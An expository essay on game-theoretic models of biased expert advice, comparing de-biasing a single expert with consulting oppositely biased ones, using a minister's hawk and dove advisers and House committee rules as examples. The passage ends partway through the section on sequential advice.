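# Consulting Oppositely Biased Experts Instead of De-biasing One

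## What one biased expert holds back

People who make decisions often rely on experts who know more than they do but want something slightly different. A minister listens to generals, a board to its division heads, and a growing number of people to AI models. Since the early 1980s, economists have worked out how much such experts will reveal. Their results bear on whether a decision maker who distrusts an expert's leanings should try to correct them or leave them alone and consult a second expert who leans the opposite way.

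Suppose a defence minister must decide how many of twelve battalions to send to a border. Her adviser knows how many the situation calls for, but she does not. He is a hawk who always wants one battalion more than the right number. She could try to train the bias out of him, which is hard with a general but easier with an AI model, whose developer can train it further. Or she could hire a dove, who always wants too few, and listen to both. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, studied leaders with a cabinet of such advisers and found that a hawk and a dove can reveal more together than either does alone. To judge the value of either remedy, we first need to know how much the hawk's bias harms her decision when he is her only adviser.

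The *expert* is the informed human or AI who gives advice and cares what happens. The *decision maker* hears the advice and chooses the action. The *state* is the fact that determines the best action, here the number of battalions the border needs. The *bias*, written b, is the gap between the action the expert wants and the action that is best for the decision maker in the same state.

### Cheap talk

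The standard account of a single biased expert is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In its most familiar version, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and before any advice every value is equally likely. The decision maker wants an action equal to the state, and the expert wants an action equal to the state plus b. On this scale the twelve battalions are 1 and the hawk's bias is 1/12. Battalions divide into companies, so the right number need not be whole. Each person's penalty is the square of the distance between the action taken and the one he or she wanted, so one miss by four battalions is as bad as sixteen misses by one. The *loss* is the expected squared distance between the action taken and the best action.

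The hawk knows the state exactly. The minister knows how biased he is, but she cannot check what he says or commit in advance to following it. He also faces no direct penalty for anything he says, so his advice is *cheap talk*.

Cheap talk can still carry information. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm with two jobs to fill and a recruit, Sally, who alone knows whether her ability is high or low. If she would prefer the demanding job when her ability is high and the easy one when it is low, she will say which she is, and the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it in either case, the firm learns nothing from what she says. Sobel (2007), a set of lecture slides also titled *Cheap Talk*, gives the general requirements: the expert's preferences must change with the state, and they must overlap to some degree with the decision maker's.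 The hawk meets both because he, like the minister, wants more battalions when the threat is greater, though he always wants one more than the minister does.

What the adviser says depends on how the minister will respond, and how she should respond depends on how he chooses what to say. An *equilibrium* is a pattern of advice and response in which neither can do better by changing strategy alone. One equilibrium, which economists call *babbling*, always exists. The minister ignores the adviser, so he loses nothing by giving advice unrelated to the situation at the border, and because his advice is unrelated, she is right to ignore it. She sends six battalions whatever he says, and her loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

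### Why an exact report fails

Suppose the border needs four battalions and the hawk wants five. If the minister takes him at his word, he says "five" and gets five. If she subtracts one battalion because she knows his bias, he says "six". Farrell and Rabin point out that the speaker inflates the claim by whatever the listener will subtract. *Full revelation*, an equilibrium in which the decision maker learns the state exactly, is therefore impossible for any bias above zero.

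That conclusion depends on the state being able to take any value on the scale. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a lecture for MIT students, gives an example with only four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. If the state is 0 and the decision maker believes the expert, the expert will claim 1/4, because the decision is then 1/16 away from what he wants instead of 3/16. If the bias is below 1/8, even the smallest possible exaggeration, 1/4, moves the decision further from what he wants than the truth does, so he tells the truth.

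In the continuous case, the same principle keeps some of the advice useful. Suppose the minister treats everything the hawk says as one of a few coarse statements, such as "a small force will do" or "this needs a large one". The hawk can then no longer exaggerate by one battalion. He can only move from one coarse statement to the next, which may lead the minister to send a force further above the size he wants than the truth would leave her below it. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of the game works this way. The expert in effect reports only which interval the state lies in, and the decision maker chooses the best action for that interval.

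### Why each interval is longer than the last

Each boundary lies where the expert is indifferent between the two neighbouring actions, since he must prefer the lower action just below it and the higher one just above it. Under squared losses, he is indifferent when his preferred action is halfway between the two.

Since all states are equally likely, the decision maker's best action for an interval is its midpoint. The lower action therefore lies half the lower interval's length below the boundary, and the upper action half the upper interval's length above it. The expert's preferred action lies b above the boundary. His distances to the two actions are equal only if

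half the lower length + b = half the upper length − b,

so the upper interval is longer than the lower by 4b. The same condition holds at every boundary, and each interval is 4b longer than the one before it. An expert who leans upward thus gives his finest distinctions at the bottom of the scale and his vaguest at the top. The hawk is most precise when he recommends a small force, since that is the advice his bias gives him least reason to invent.

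The growth in length also limits how many intervals there can be. If the first has length ℓ, the N lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), and this total must be 1 with ℓ still above zero. So N intervals fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give the resulting cut-offs: a second interval needs b below 1/4, a third needs b below 1/12, and a fourth needs b below 1/24. At a bias of 1/4 or more only babbling is left. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, write the largest possible number in one line:

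N = ⌈ −1/2 + 1/2 · √(1 + 2/b) ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

The loss takes one more step. Inside an interval of length ℓ the midpoint misses the state by ℓ²/12 in mean squared distance, and the state falls in that interval with probability ℓ. Adding up ℓ³/12 over all the intervals gives

loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss if the N intervals were equal. The second is the extra loss because they are unequal, and it grows with the square of the bias.

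### The hawk with a bias of one battalion

For b = 1/12, the square root in the formula is √25 = 5, so N is exactly 2. With three intervals, the shortest would have length zero. The two lengths differ by 4b = 1/3 and add up to 1, so they are 1/3 and 2/3, and the split falls at 1/3.

The hawk tells the minister either that the border needs fewer than four battalions or that it needs more than four. She sends two if he says fewer and eight if he says more. When the border needs exactly four, he wants five, so two and eight are equally bad for him. When it needs three, he wants four. Telling the truth gets him two, which is two too few, and lying gets him eight, which is four too many, so he tells the truth out of self-interest.

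The minister's loss is 1/48 + 1/144 = 1/36, or 0.028, compared with 0.083 without advice. One bit of information from an adviser with a known bias therefore removes two thirds of her loss. Her root-mean-square error falls from about three and a half battalions to two.

Despite the hawk's bias, she sends the right number of battalions on average. She sends two a third of the time and eight the rest, an average of six, which is also the average of the right numbers. She has already allowed for his bias, but she loses detail. The hawk loses too. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, point out that the expert's expected loss always exceeds the decision maker's by b², which makes his loss 5/144 here. If he could commit to reporting the exact number every time, his loss would be only 1/144. He would gladly do so before learning the state, but would want to break the commitment afterward.

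Babbling is also an equilibrium at b = 1/12, so there has to be some reason to expect the informative one. Jain and Roy offer a fairly good reason, which is that both parties prefer equilibria with more intervals. Farrell and Rabin are warier of any general rule that talk will convey as much as it can. In another of their examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing and would earn more by keeping it to herself until the firm hires her as a manager. The revealing equilibrium there survives only if the firm treats even her refusal to answer as an answer. The hawk has no comparable interest in silence, so the equilibrium with the most intervals is a sensible forecast for him. But a minister convinced that hawks' advice is uninformative could go on believing it, because the hawk, knowing this, would have no reason to make his advice informative.

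### Letting the expert decide

The minister could also let the hawk decide. He knows the right number and would always send one more, so her loss would be b² = 1/144, or about 0.007. That is a quarter of what she loses by deciding herself on his advice.

Dessein found in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that the decision maker does better to delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her own uncertainty. The formula above gives the same result for the uniform case. When the advice carries any information, N is at least 2, so the factor (N² − 1)/3 is at least 1 and the loss from advice exceeds b², the loss from delegating. Delegation remains better even after the advice becomes worthless, until b reaches about 0.29, or three and a half battalions out of twelve. Past that point, she should ignore the expert and send six.

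The minister gains by letting the hawk decide because her control over the decision makes his advice vague. He blurs his report because she would use a precise one to undo his extra battalion, and once she cannot undo it, he has no reason to blur it. She can do slightly better by capping his choice. Jain and Roy note that a cap on the expert's discretion deals well with small conflicts, and if the minister lets the hawk send any number of battalions up to eleven, her loss drops to about 0.006.

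Delegation works this way only if the minister cannot overrule the expert. If a hawk sends five battalions, he reveals that four was right, and a minister who can recall one will do so. Next time he will anticipate this, and they are back to cheap talk. Dessein found that even keeping a veto usually leaves the decision maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. Some ministers cannot lawfully delegate such a choice, and few users of an AI adviser would want to delegate every choice. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert chooses what to learn. He learns what serves him if he will make the decision himself, but if he has to persuade someone else, he may gather information that is equally useful to both, and then communication outperforms delegation.

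Where delegation is possible, then, a second expert or a retrained first one has to beat 0.007, a much harder target than 0.028.

*Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) surveys the other remedies economists have tried, including repeated dealings in which an expert can build a reputation and more elaborate forms of conversation. More elaborate conversation helps surprisingly little. Blume and colleagues take a bias of 1/10, for which the best ordinary equilibrium splits the scale at 0.3 and gives a loss of 0.0308. They then let the channel garble one message in 126. A decision maker who receives the lowest report must now allow for an error, so she acts a little higher than the report alone would justify. This suits an upward-biased expert and makes him willing to divide the scale into three parts instead of two. The loss falls to 0.0300, and no impartial mediator could reduce it further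 at that bias.

### What a smaller bias buys

*De-biasing* means spending effort to bring the expert's b closer to zero. With an AI expert, that effort usually goes into training. The loss formula gives how much the loss falls as b gets closer to zero. Krishna and Morgan work out the case b = 1/40, and Blume and colleagues work out b = 1/10. The other rows come from the same formulas.

| Bias b | In battalions, out of 12 | Intervals | Boundaries | Loss with advice | Loss if the expert decides |
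|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3 | 1 | none | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 1/10 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 1/12 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.0278 | 0.0069 |
| 1/24 | 0.5 | 3 | 1/6, 1/2 | 0.0139 | 0.0017 |
| 1/40 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.0083 | 0.0006 |

When the bias b is at one of the cut-offs 1/4, 1/12, 1/24 and 1/40, the loss with advice is exactly b/3, and between them it is slightly less. Halving the bias therefore roughly halves the loss. If training reduces the hawk's bias from one surplus battalion to half of one, he will distinguish three cases instead of two, namely under two battalions, two to six, and over six. The minister responds with one, four or nine battalions respectively, and her loss falls from 1/36 to 1/72.

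If the minister means to keep the decision herself, de-biasing a badly biased expert helps only if it brings his bias below 1/4. A hawk who wanted six battalions too many and, after much work, wants only three too many still tells her nothing.

Advice improves only slowly as the expert's bias shrinks. An expert whose bias is just 1/40 of the scale still sorts the whole range into four bins, the last covering everything from 0.6 upward. Under delegation, where the expert makes the decision, the loss falls with the square of the bias. The loss from advice is therefore four times the loss from delegation at b = 1/12, and about thirteen times at b = 1/40.

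The formulas do not give the cost of de-biasing, but they give an upper bound on its benefit. If the minister takes the hawk's advice, removing his bias of 1/12 entirely saves her 1/36, and each half of the reduction contributes equally. If she can let him decide, removing the bias saves only 1/144, and three quarters of that comes from the first half of the reduction.

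## Two opposed experts who report at the same time: the legislative committee models

Political scientists arrived at the problem of the hawk and the dove by studying the United States Congress. The House of Representatives sends its bills to committees, whose members usually know more about the subject than other representatives do and often want something different, so the House is in much the same position as the minister. The House also sets its own procedure by majority vote. Since about 1870 it has used that power to consider some committee bills on terms that restrict or forbid amendments, and in the late 1870s it passed several major bills that way without any debate.

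Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, asked why a majority that could rewrite any bill would agree not to. Their answer resembles the case for letting the hawk decide. A committee that expects the House to undo its slant has reason to be vague. Its knowledge then has little effect on the law, and since studying the subject takes effort in their model, the committee often doesn't do it. If the House gives up its right to amend, it gets a bill that is slanted but better informed. Gilligan and Krehbiel found that this leaves the House better off unless its preferences are extremely far from the committee's or study takes too much effort.

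The committee members in that model had identical preferences. In 1989 the same two authors modeled a committee whose members had preferences on both sides of the House's. They asked what the House could learn from a divided committee and whether restricting amendments would still help.

### Three rules for using the advice

Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, restate the 1989 model in Crawford and Sobel's setting, with the same scale and penalties. Two committee members know the state exactly. One wants an action b above it and the other an action b below it, and the House knows both biases. They send their messages at the same time, so neither hears the other's first. The House, represented by its median voter, then acts.

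Suppose the House, instead of the minister, decides how many of the twelve battalions go to the border. A hawk and a dove sit on the committee, each with a bias of one battalion, so b is again 1/12. The legislative rule determines what the House may do with their messages.

Under the *open rule*, the House may send any number it likes, so what the two members say is only advice.

Under the *closed rule*, one member proposes a bill and the other may only make a speech about it. The House must choose between the bill and a *status quo*, a number fixed beforehand.

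Under the *modified rule*, both members propose, and the House chooses among the two proposals and the status quo.

### The open rule in the 1989 equilibrium

When the hawk and the dove name the same number, the House believes them and sends that number. When they name different numbers, the House knows that at least one of them is lying, but not which. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, the House then ignores both reports and sends six, its best choice without advice.

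Suppose the border needs three battalions. The House sends three if both members report that number, and six if their reports conflict. The hawk wants four, so he would rather accept three than contradict the dove and get six. The dove wants two, so six is even worse for her, and both members tell the truth.

If the border needs five battalions, the hawk wants six and can get six by contradicting the dove, so an honest agreement on five cannot last. If it needs seven, the dove wants six and would break the agreement. In general, the prospect of six keeps both members honest only when the right number is at least 2b from the middle of the scale. Between 1/2 − 2b and 1/2 + 2b, here between four and eight battalions, the House learns only that the number is in this range, and it sends six.

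A lone hawk is vaguest about large forces. The opposed pair reports both small and large forces exactly, so the House loses information only about medium-sized ones.

The uninformative range is 4b wide, so by the interval formula it adds (4b)³/12 to the loss, which comes to

loss = 16b³/3.

For b = 1/12 this loss is 1/324, or about 0.003, compared with 0.028 when the lone hawk advises and 0.007 when he decides. Consulting the pair is better than handing the decision to one of them as long as b is below 3/16, or two and a quarter battalions.

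Because the loss in this formula is proportional to the cube of the bias, halving the bias of both experts in an opposed pair cuts the loss by a factor of eight, while halving a lone expert's bias only roughly halves it. In this equilibrium, de-biasing therefore removes a larger share of the loss when there are two opposed experts, although there is less loss to remove.

The House's response to a contradiction is also sensible. Suppose the hawk says "twelve" and the dove says "none" whenever the right number is between four and eight. Contradictions are then normal, and the House can infer from each one that the number is in that range. Six is its best response, so the House does not have to threaten anything it would not want to carry out.

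### The closed rule and the compromise bill

Now the hawk proposes a bill and the dove speaks on it. The House passes the bill if the dove's speech supports it and otherwise keeps the status quo of six battalions.

When the border needs three battalions, the hawk proposes four. The dove wants two, but she prefers four to six, so she supports the bill and the House gets one battalion too many. When the border needs ten, the hawk proposes eleven, and the dove, who wants nine, prefers eleven to six.

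When the border needs a force between five and seven, the hawk wants more than the status quo of six and the dove wants less. The dove opposes any increase, and the House stays at six. The House loses information, since it sends the same force whether the border needs five or seven.

When the border needs between seven and nine, the hawk has to compromise. Suppose it needs eight. The hawk would like nine, but the dove wants seven, so she prefers the status quo of six to nine. He therefore proposes eight, which is as far from seven as six is. The dove is then indifferent between the bill and the status quo and lets the bill pass, so the House gets exactly the right number.

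The states in which the House cannot tell what the border needs now span 2b, half as much as under the open rule. Each bill outside that range corresponds to one state, so the House could work out the right number of battalions from it, but the rule does not let it remove the hawk's extra battalion. The closed rule therefore depends on the House keeping its promise not to amend, just as delegation depended on the minister being unable to recall a battalion.

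Gilligan and Krehbiel split the House's loss into two parts. The informational part is the variance of the gap between the action taken and the best action. The distributional part is the square of the average gap, which is what the House gives away to the member who writes the bill. The two parts below follow from the payoffs that Battaglini and colleagues set out.

| | Informational part | Distributional part |
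|---|---|---|
| Open rule | 16b³/3 | 0 |
| Closed rule | (16b³/3)(1 − 3b) | b²(1 − 4b)² |

In the 1989 model, the closed rule makes the outcome more predictable for the House than the open rule does, but it also introduces a slant. At b = 1/12, the closed rule removes a quarter of the informational part of the House's loss but leaves the House with two thirds of a battalion too many on average. Its total loss is 0.0054, against 0.0031 under the open rule. The totals are equal at b = 1/8, or one and a half battalions, and the House does better under the closed rule when members are more biased than that.

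The total loss under the closed rule simplifies to b² − 8b³/3. The House would lose b² if it let the hawk decide everything. At b = 1/12, the status quo and the dove's right to speak against the hawk reduce that loss by a little over a fifth.

### A response to conflict that makes every lie unprofitable

In both of these equilibria, the House takes the same action whenever the two members disagree. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, proved that with opposed members the House can do much better, and that under the open rule it can learn the state exactly. Battaglini and colleagues explain that this is possible because the House's response depends on what the two members said.

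Suppose the hawk says seven and the dove says six. The House considers each possible lie in turn.

If the dove is honest, the border needs six and the hawk wants seven. The hawk would have got six by telling the truth. Any force strictly between six and eight is closer to seven than six is, so it would reward him for lying.

If the hawk is honest, the border needs seven and the dove wants six. Any force strictly between five and seven would reward her.

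The House must therefore avoid everything between five and eight. Splitting the difference at six and a half, as most people would, benefits whichever of them lied. Sending five does not. If the hawk lied, he wanted seven battalions and got five, when the truth would have gotten him six. If the dove lied, she wanted six and got five instead of seven, which leaves her one battalion from her wish either way. Sending four would leave her strictly worse off for lying too.

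The same reasoning gives a complete rule. Write h for the hawk's report and d for the dove's.

- If h and d are equal, the House sends that number.
- If h is below d, it sends any number between them.
- If h is above d, it sends whichever is smaller, d or h − 2b. When h is less than 2b, so that h − 2b would be negative, it sends d + 2b instead.

Neither expert gains by telling the usual lie while the other is truthful. If the hawk exaggerates while the dove truthfully reports d, the outcome is at most d, which is no higher than if he had been honest. If the dove understates while the hawk truthfully reports h, the outcome is at most h − 2b. Her ideal is h − b, so she misses it by at least b, and she would have missed it by b if she had told the truth.

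In the exceptional case near the bottom of the scale, the House sends d + 2b. A hawk who exaggerates then gets a force b above his ideal, whereas honesty would have given him one b below it. A dove who understates gets a larger force than the truth would have brought. If the hawk understates or the dove overstates, the action can only move away from what the liar wants. Since both members tell the truth, they always agree, and the House's loss is zero.

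The construction fails when the biases are too large for the scale. Suppose each member has a bias of four battalions, and the hawk reports six and a half while the dove reports six. The House would have to send at least eight fewer than the hawk's report, which is a negative number, or at least eight more than the dove's, which is at least fourteen when there are only twelve battalions. Some response always fits if b is at most 1/4, but for any larger b, no response fits certain reports near the middle of the scale.

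So the advice of a hawk who wants almost three battalions too many is nearly useless alone, but it can help the House learn the exact number if a dove who wants almost three too few reports at the same time.

### The closed rule falls behind

Krishna and Morgan found that with opposed members the House can reach full efficiency under the open and modified rules, but never under the closed rule. Full revelation under the open rule overturns the informational half of the 1989 conclusion.

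The closed rule always fails because the member who writes the bill can propose the status quo. If the border needs five and the status quo is six, the hawk prefers six and gets it by proposing six. The dove's speech cannot prevent this because the House's two options are then the same. Under the modified rule, the House can also choose the dove's proposal, so the hawk cannot confine it to six.

The closed rule does better in Krishna and Morgan's analysis than in the 1989 equilibrium, however. They count the members as agreeing only when their messages are identical, which stops the hawk from adding his battalion to every bill. In their best closed-rule equilibrium, the House sends exactly the right number of battalions unless that number is within 2b of the status quo, here between four and eight. If it is between five and seven, the House stays at six. If it is between four and five or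 between seven and eight, the hawk offers a compromise bill that leans towards six. The average slant is zero and the loss is 4b³/3, a quarter of the loss from the 1989 open-rule equilibrium.

The formulas give these losses. The closed-rule figures hold only if the status quo is far enough from both ends of the scale.

| Bias b | In battalions, out of 12 | One expert, open rule | Opposed pair, open rule (1989) | Opposed pair, closed rule (1989) | Opposed pair, open rule (2001) | Opposed pair, closed rule (2001) |
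|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 1 | 0.0278 | 0.0031 | 0.0054 | 0 | 0.0008 |
| 1/10 | 1.2 | 0.0308 | 0.0053 | 0.0073 | 0 | 0.0013 |
| 1/5 | 2.4 | 0.0608 | 0.0427 | 0.0187 | 0 | 0.0107 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0208 | 0 | 0.0208 |

In the last row, the pair of experts is useless under the open rule in the 1989 paper but perfectly informative in the 2001 paper. The experts, their biases and the rule are the same in both papers, and only the House's response to contradictory reports differs.

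The value of de-biasing also depends on which equilibrium the House can count on. In the 2001 equilibrium, reducing the members' biases gains the House nothing once they are at or below 1/4, whereas in the 1989 equilibrium every reduction helps.

### Committees of one mind

Krishna and Morgan found that when committee members share the same preferences, every equilibrium loses information under every rule. The closed rule loses less than the open rule, and this gain in information outweighs the committee's slant however far its preferences are from the House's. This result removes the exception for extreme divergence that Gilligan and Krehbiel made in 1987.

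In these models, a committee whose members share the same preferences is a single player with a single message. But if two hawks reported separately, the House could announce that it would follow the lower of their two reports. Neither hawk could then gain by lying alone, since exaggerating would change nothing and understating would shrink the force. So when experts report simultaneously, a second expert can expose a lone liar whichever way the second expert is biased.

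Two hawks can both gain from the same lie, though. If each adds one battalion to the true number, the House sends one too many, which both prefer. A hawk and a dove have no such lie, because any change from the right number that pleases one hurts the other. When experts report simultaneously, the main advantage of choosing opposed ones is therefore that they have no reason to agree on a false story.

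### Krehbiel's objection

Krehbiel (2001) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Plausibility of Signals by a Heterogeneous Committee*. He thought the new results for like-minded committees made little difference to what we should expect to observe in a legislature. The results for mixed committees did contradict the earlier claims, and here he found the signalling "distinctly less plausible" than before.

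The reports of seven and six show the difficulty. The House has to send five, and since it cannot commit in advance, it must believe at that moment that five is right. Yet both experts know the right number, and both named a higher one. If the dove had said 6.99, the House would still have had to send five, so a difference of a hundredth of a battalion would leave the border with two fewer battalions. Honest experts could cause this by measuring the threat even slightly differently.

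In the model's defence, the House never has to act on this belief, because contradictions never happen when both members are honest. Probability theory does not determine what to conclude from an event that had no chance of occurring, so a modeller may choose any conclusion. Gilligan and Krehbiel also chose one, but theirs is simpler and still makes sense if contradictions are common. If the House could bind itself to a written procedure for handling contradictions, the objection would not apply, because the House would follow the procedure whatever it believed. But then its experts would no longer be engaged in cheap talk, and the House would have given up some of its freedom, as it does under the closed rule.

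I think the objection is a good reason not to predict full revelation, but it does not refute the proof that full revelation is possible. Both patterns are equilibria of the same game, and we can't tell from theory alone which one people will follow. In the laboratory test by Battaglini and colleagues, the decision makers' results worsened as the biases grew, as they do in the 1989 equilibrium.

Krehbiel's other objection was that the House had tended to use restrictive rules with mixed committees. The 1989 model gives a reason for this pattern, at least when the members' biases are large. But if mixed committees reveal everything under the open rule, the House has no informational reason to use restrictive rules with them.

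This point is weaker than the one about plausibility. Battaglini and colleagues describe the field evidence on the theory as conflicting. They point out that judging whether an expert reported honestly requires knowing what the expert knew, which congressional records rarely show. The House also has other reasons to restrict amendments. From 1979 onward, the majority party's leaders and the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate for major bills, increasingly used restrictive rules. Party leaders may want to protect a bill from amendment whether or not anyone has learned anything from the committee.

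### Evidence from the House

*Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (Ambrus, Sándor and You, 2012) is the most direct later test, using bills from January 2001 to January 2011. In its model, an outside interest group knows something the House does not and talks to a committee, which proposes a bill to the House. If the group's bias is small, the House does best to pick a committee that shares the group's preferences and give it a closed rule. If the bias is moderate, the closed rule is still best, but with a committee whose preferences lie between the group's and the House's. If the bias is large, the House should use the open rule and a committee biased against the group. This opposed committee helps even though it has no information of its own and only passes on what it hears.

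Interest groups do not appear in the records, so Ambrus and colleagues used the bill's sponsor instead. They estimated preferences from roll-call votes, with the committee chair representing the committee and the majority leader representing the House. The estimated probability of a closed rule fell as the sponsor's bias grew, from close to 1 for sponsors with almost no bias to close to 0 for the most biased.

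They also looked at bills that the House could have sent to any of several committees, a little over three on average. Unless the sponsor was very biased, the bill usually went to the committee closest to the sponsor's views.

These findings fit the models with one informed party, particularly the idea that the House gives up control when the conflict of interest is small. They provide much less evidence about the hawk and the dove. Using the chair's votes to represent a whole committee leaves out any disagreement inside it, so the data cannot show whether mixed committees tell the House more, or which of the two open-rule equilibria is closer to what happens. Ambrus and colleagues also did not concentrate on the most relevant prediction for opposed experts, that a strongly biased source should go through a committee biased the other way.

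The variation was large even for the relationships they did find, and the House used both open and closed rules with substantial probability over most of the range of sponsors' biases. Ambrus and colleagues attribute this partly to crude measurement, since a representative's average position over many votes may differ from their position on a particular bill, and partly to the other purposes that committees serve. They cite a review by Groseclose and King, who compared the informational theory with three rivals, which hold that committees share out benefits among districts, enforce party discipline, or protect the House in its dealings with the Senate. None of the four theories fitted all the known facts about Congress.

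## Two experts who speak in turn: when the second adds something and when it does not

Committee members in those models report at the same time, but cabinet advisers usually speak one after another. *A Model of Expertise*, the paper with the cabinet of hawks and doves, covers this case. One expert speaks publicly, the second speaks after hearing the first, and then the minister decides. Otherwise the game is the same as the committee's under the open rule, with the minister in place of the House.

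The second expert knows nothing that the first does not, so the minister would gain nothing from the second if the first were honest. Any gain from the second therefore comes from a change in what the first is willing to say.

Speaking in turn also puts a stricter condition on equilibrium. The second expert's answer must serve him once he has heard the first statement, even if that statement was an unexpected lie. He therefore can't deter a lie by planning an answer he would not want to give after hearing it. The minister, too, must do what she thinks best after every pair of statements. Krishna and Morgan chose this form partly because full revelation from simultaneous reports is fragile and disappears if the experts' knowledge contains even a very small error. It also disappears when the experts speak in turn, which is much easier to analyse than errors in their knowledge.

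### Why the minister cannot learn everything

The simplest case is two hawks. The minister can keep them honest by following the lower of their two reports if they report simultaneously, but not if they speak in turn. Suppose the border needs five battalions and each hawk has a bias of one, so both want six. The first says "six". The minister will then send five if the second says "five" and six if he says "six", so he says "six" too. The first hawk exaggerates because he can foresee this.

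With a hawk and a dove, the difficulty arises only near the end of the scale. Suppose the dove speaks first, she wants one battalion fewer than the border needs, the hawk wants one more, and the minister always learns the right number. When the border needs 11.8 battalions, the dove wants 10.8, so she would like to say whatever she says when it needs 11.5. To stop her, the hawk must have a reply that raises the force to at least 11.8. But he could give the same reply when the border needs only 11.5. He then wants 12.5, so he prefers any force between 11.8 and the maximum of twelve over the right one. The minister therefore cannot always learn the right number, because either the dove understates the need when it is 11.8 or the hawk overstates it when it is 11.5.

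Lower on the scale, this problem can be avoided because the hawk's answer can lead to a force so large that he wouldn't want it if the dove were honest. At the top of the scale, such an answer is impossible because no larger force is available. Krishna and Morgan proved that no pair of experts, whichever way their biases point, can produce full revelation when each speaks once, in turn.

### Two hawks are no better than the milder one

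Krishna and Morgan work through an example with a mild hawk, whose bias is 1/40, about a third of a battalion, and a strong hawk, whose bias is 1/9, about one and a third battalions. The mild hawk alone divides the scale into four intervals and leaves the minister with a loss of 0.0083. The strong hawk alone divides it into two intervals, split at 5/18, and leaves her with a loss of 0.0332.

If neither expert knew that the minister was consulting the other, she could combine their reports. The strong hawk's boundary at 5/18 would split one of the mild hawk's intervals, and the minister's loss would fall slightly to 0.0081.

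That combination doesn't last once the experts know about each other. The extra boundary shortens the interval that starts at 0.1, so the minister's action for it drops from 0.2 to about 0.19. When the state is just under 0.1, the mild hawk wants nearly 0.125. He used to be almost indifferent between 0.05 and 0.2, but 0.19 is closer to what he wants than 0.05, so he now exaggerates.

In the best equilibrium that uses what both hawks say, the boundaries are at 1/72, 23/180 and 41/120, and the loss is 0.0247, three times the loss from the mild hawk alone. In units of 1/360 of the scale, the four intervals are 5, 41, 77 and 237 long. The first two increases are 36 units each, four times the mild hawk's bias, as in the single-expert case. The last is 160 units, four times the strong hawk's bias. His boundary makes the top interval so long that the other three share only about the bottom third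 of the scale.

By the same arithmetic, a second hawk never helps. At any boundary, the milder hawk must like the lower action at least as well as the higher one. If he preferred the higher one, so would the stronger hawk, and just below the boundary the first speaker could say what he normally says just above it and the second would go along. So each interval must be longer than the one beneath it by at least four times the smaller bias. When the milder hawk is consulted alone, the difference is exactly that minimum at every boundary. Adding a stronger hawk can only make the intervals more unequal, which raises the loss.

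The second hawk can still discipline the first. Krishna and Morgan describe an equilibrium with a boundary at 1/180, where the mild hawk prefers the lowest action to the second-lowest. If he asks for the lowest when the state is above the boundary, the strong hawk contradicts him and the minister takes the third action, which the mild hawk likes least of the three, so he tells the truth. But the strong hawk is punishing an understatement, and the problem with hawks is that they overstate. The loss in that equilibrium is 0.0250.

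Before anyone knows the state, all three, including the strong hawk, would agree to consult only the mild hawk. Each expert's expected loss is still the minister's plus the square of his own bias, so whatever reduces her loss reduces theirs by the same amount. Krishna and Morgan compare the result to Gresham's Law, writing that "Bad advice drives out good advice."

The proof covers equilibria in which a greater need never brings a smaller force, but others exist. With biases of 11/160 and 3/20, the minister can send 0.19 when the state is between 0.1 and 0.28 but only 0.1475 when it is between 0.28 and 0.34. Both hawks would prefer 0.19 in that second range, but the first doesn't ask for it because the second would then contradict him and raise the force to 0.67. The loss in this equilibrium is 0.0271, compared with 0.0219 if the minister listened only to the first hawk, so adding the second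 hawk doesn't help here either.

### A hawk and a dove who each draw one line

Now the second adviser is a dove instead of a hawk, and each adviser has a bias of one battalion, so b is 1/12. Consulted alone, the hawk draws a single line at four battalions and the dove, by symmetry, one at eight. If neither knew about the other, the minister could combine their answers into three equal ranges, with a loss of 1/108, or 0.0093.

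When they do know about each other, the hawk becomes less reliable. Claiming a large need brought eight battalions when he was the only expert, but it brings six when a dove also says that the need is below eight. If the border needs 3.9, the hawk wants 4.9, which is much closer to six than to two, so he falsely claims a large need. The dividing line he can report honestly therefore moves down to two and two thirds battalions. At that need he wants three and two thirds, halfway between the two forces he can bring about, one and a third and six. The dove's line moves up to nine and a third for the same reason.

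On the scale from 0 to 1, the boundaries are 2/9 and 7/9. The minister sends 1⅓, 6, or 10⅔ battalions, and her loss is 0.016, compared with 0.028 with either expert alone.

This equilibrium is the same whichever expert speaks first. Krishna and Morgan note that consulting two opposed experts can always improve on consulting either one alone, using strategies that don't depend on the speaking order. A minister who can't control who speaks first can therefore still expect some gain in principle, though she can do far better if she can control it.

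### A test for the second speaker

The dove speaks first and names a number, and the hawk speaks second. The minister then asks whether the hawk would gain from being believed if the dove's number were correct. If so, the hawk's statement is *self-serving* and she disregards it; otherwise, she believes him.

Suppose the dove says "five". If five is right, the hawk wants six, and he prefers any force strictly between five and seven to five. A claim in that range is self-serving, so the minister sends five. If the dove were honest, the hawk would gain nothing from a claim of seven or more, so the minister takes such a claim as a sign that the dove was not honest and sends the number the hawk names. In general, the minister follows the hawk if his number exceeds the dove's by at least 2b, where b is the hawk's bias, and follows the dove otherwise.

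Suppose the border does need five battalions and the dove says so. The hawk can get five by agreeing or seven by objecting. Each is one battalion away from the six he wants, so he gains nothing by objecting and agrees.

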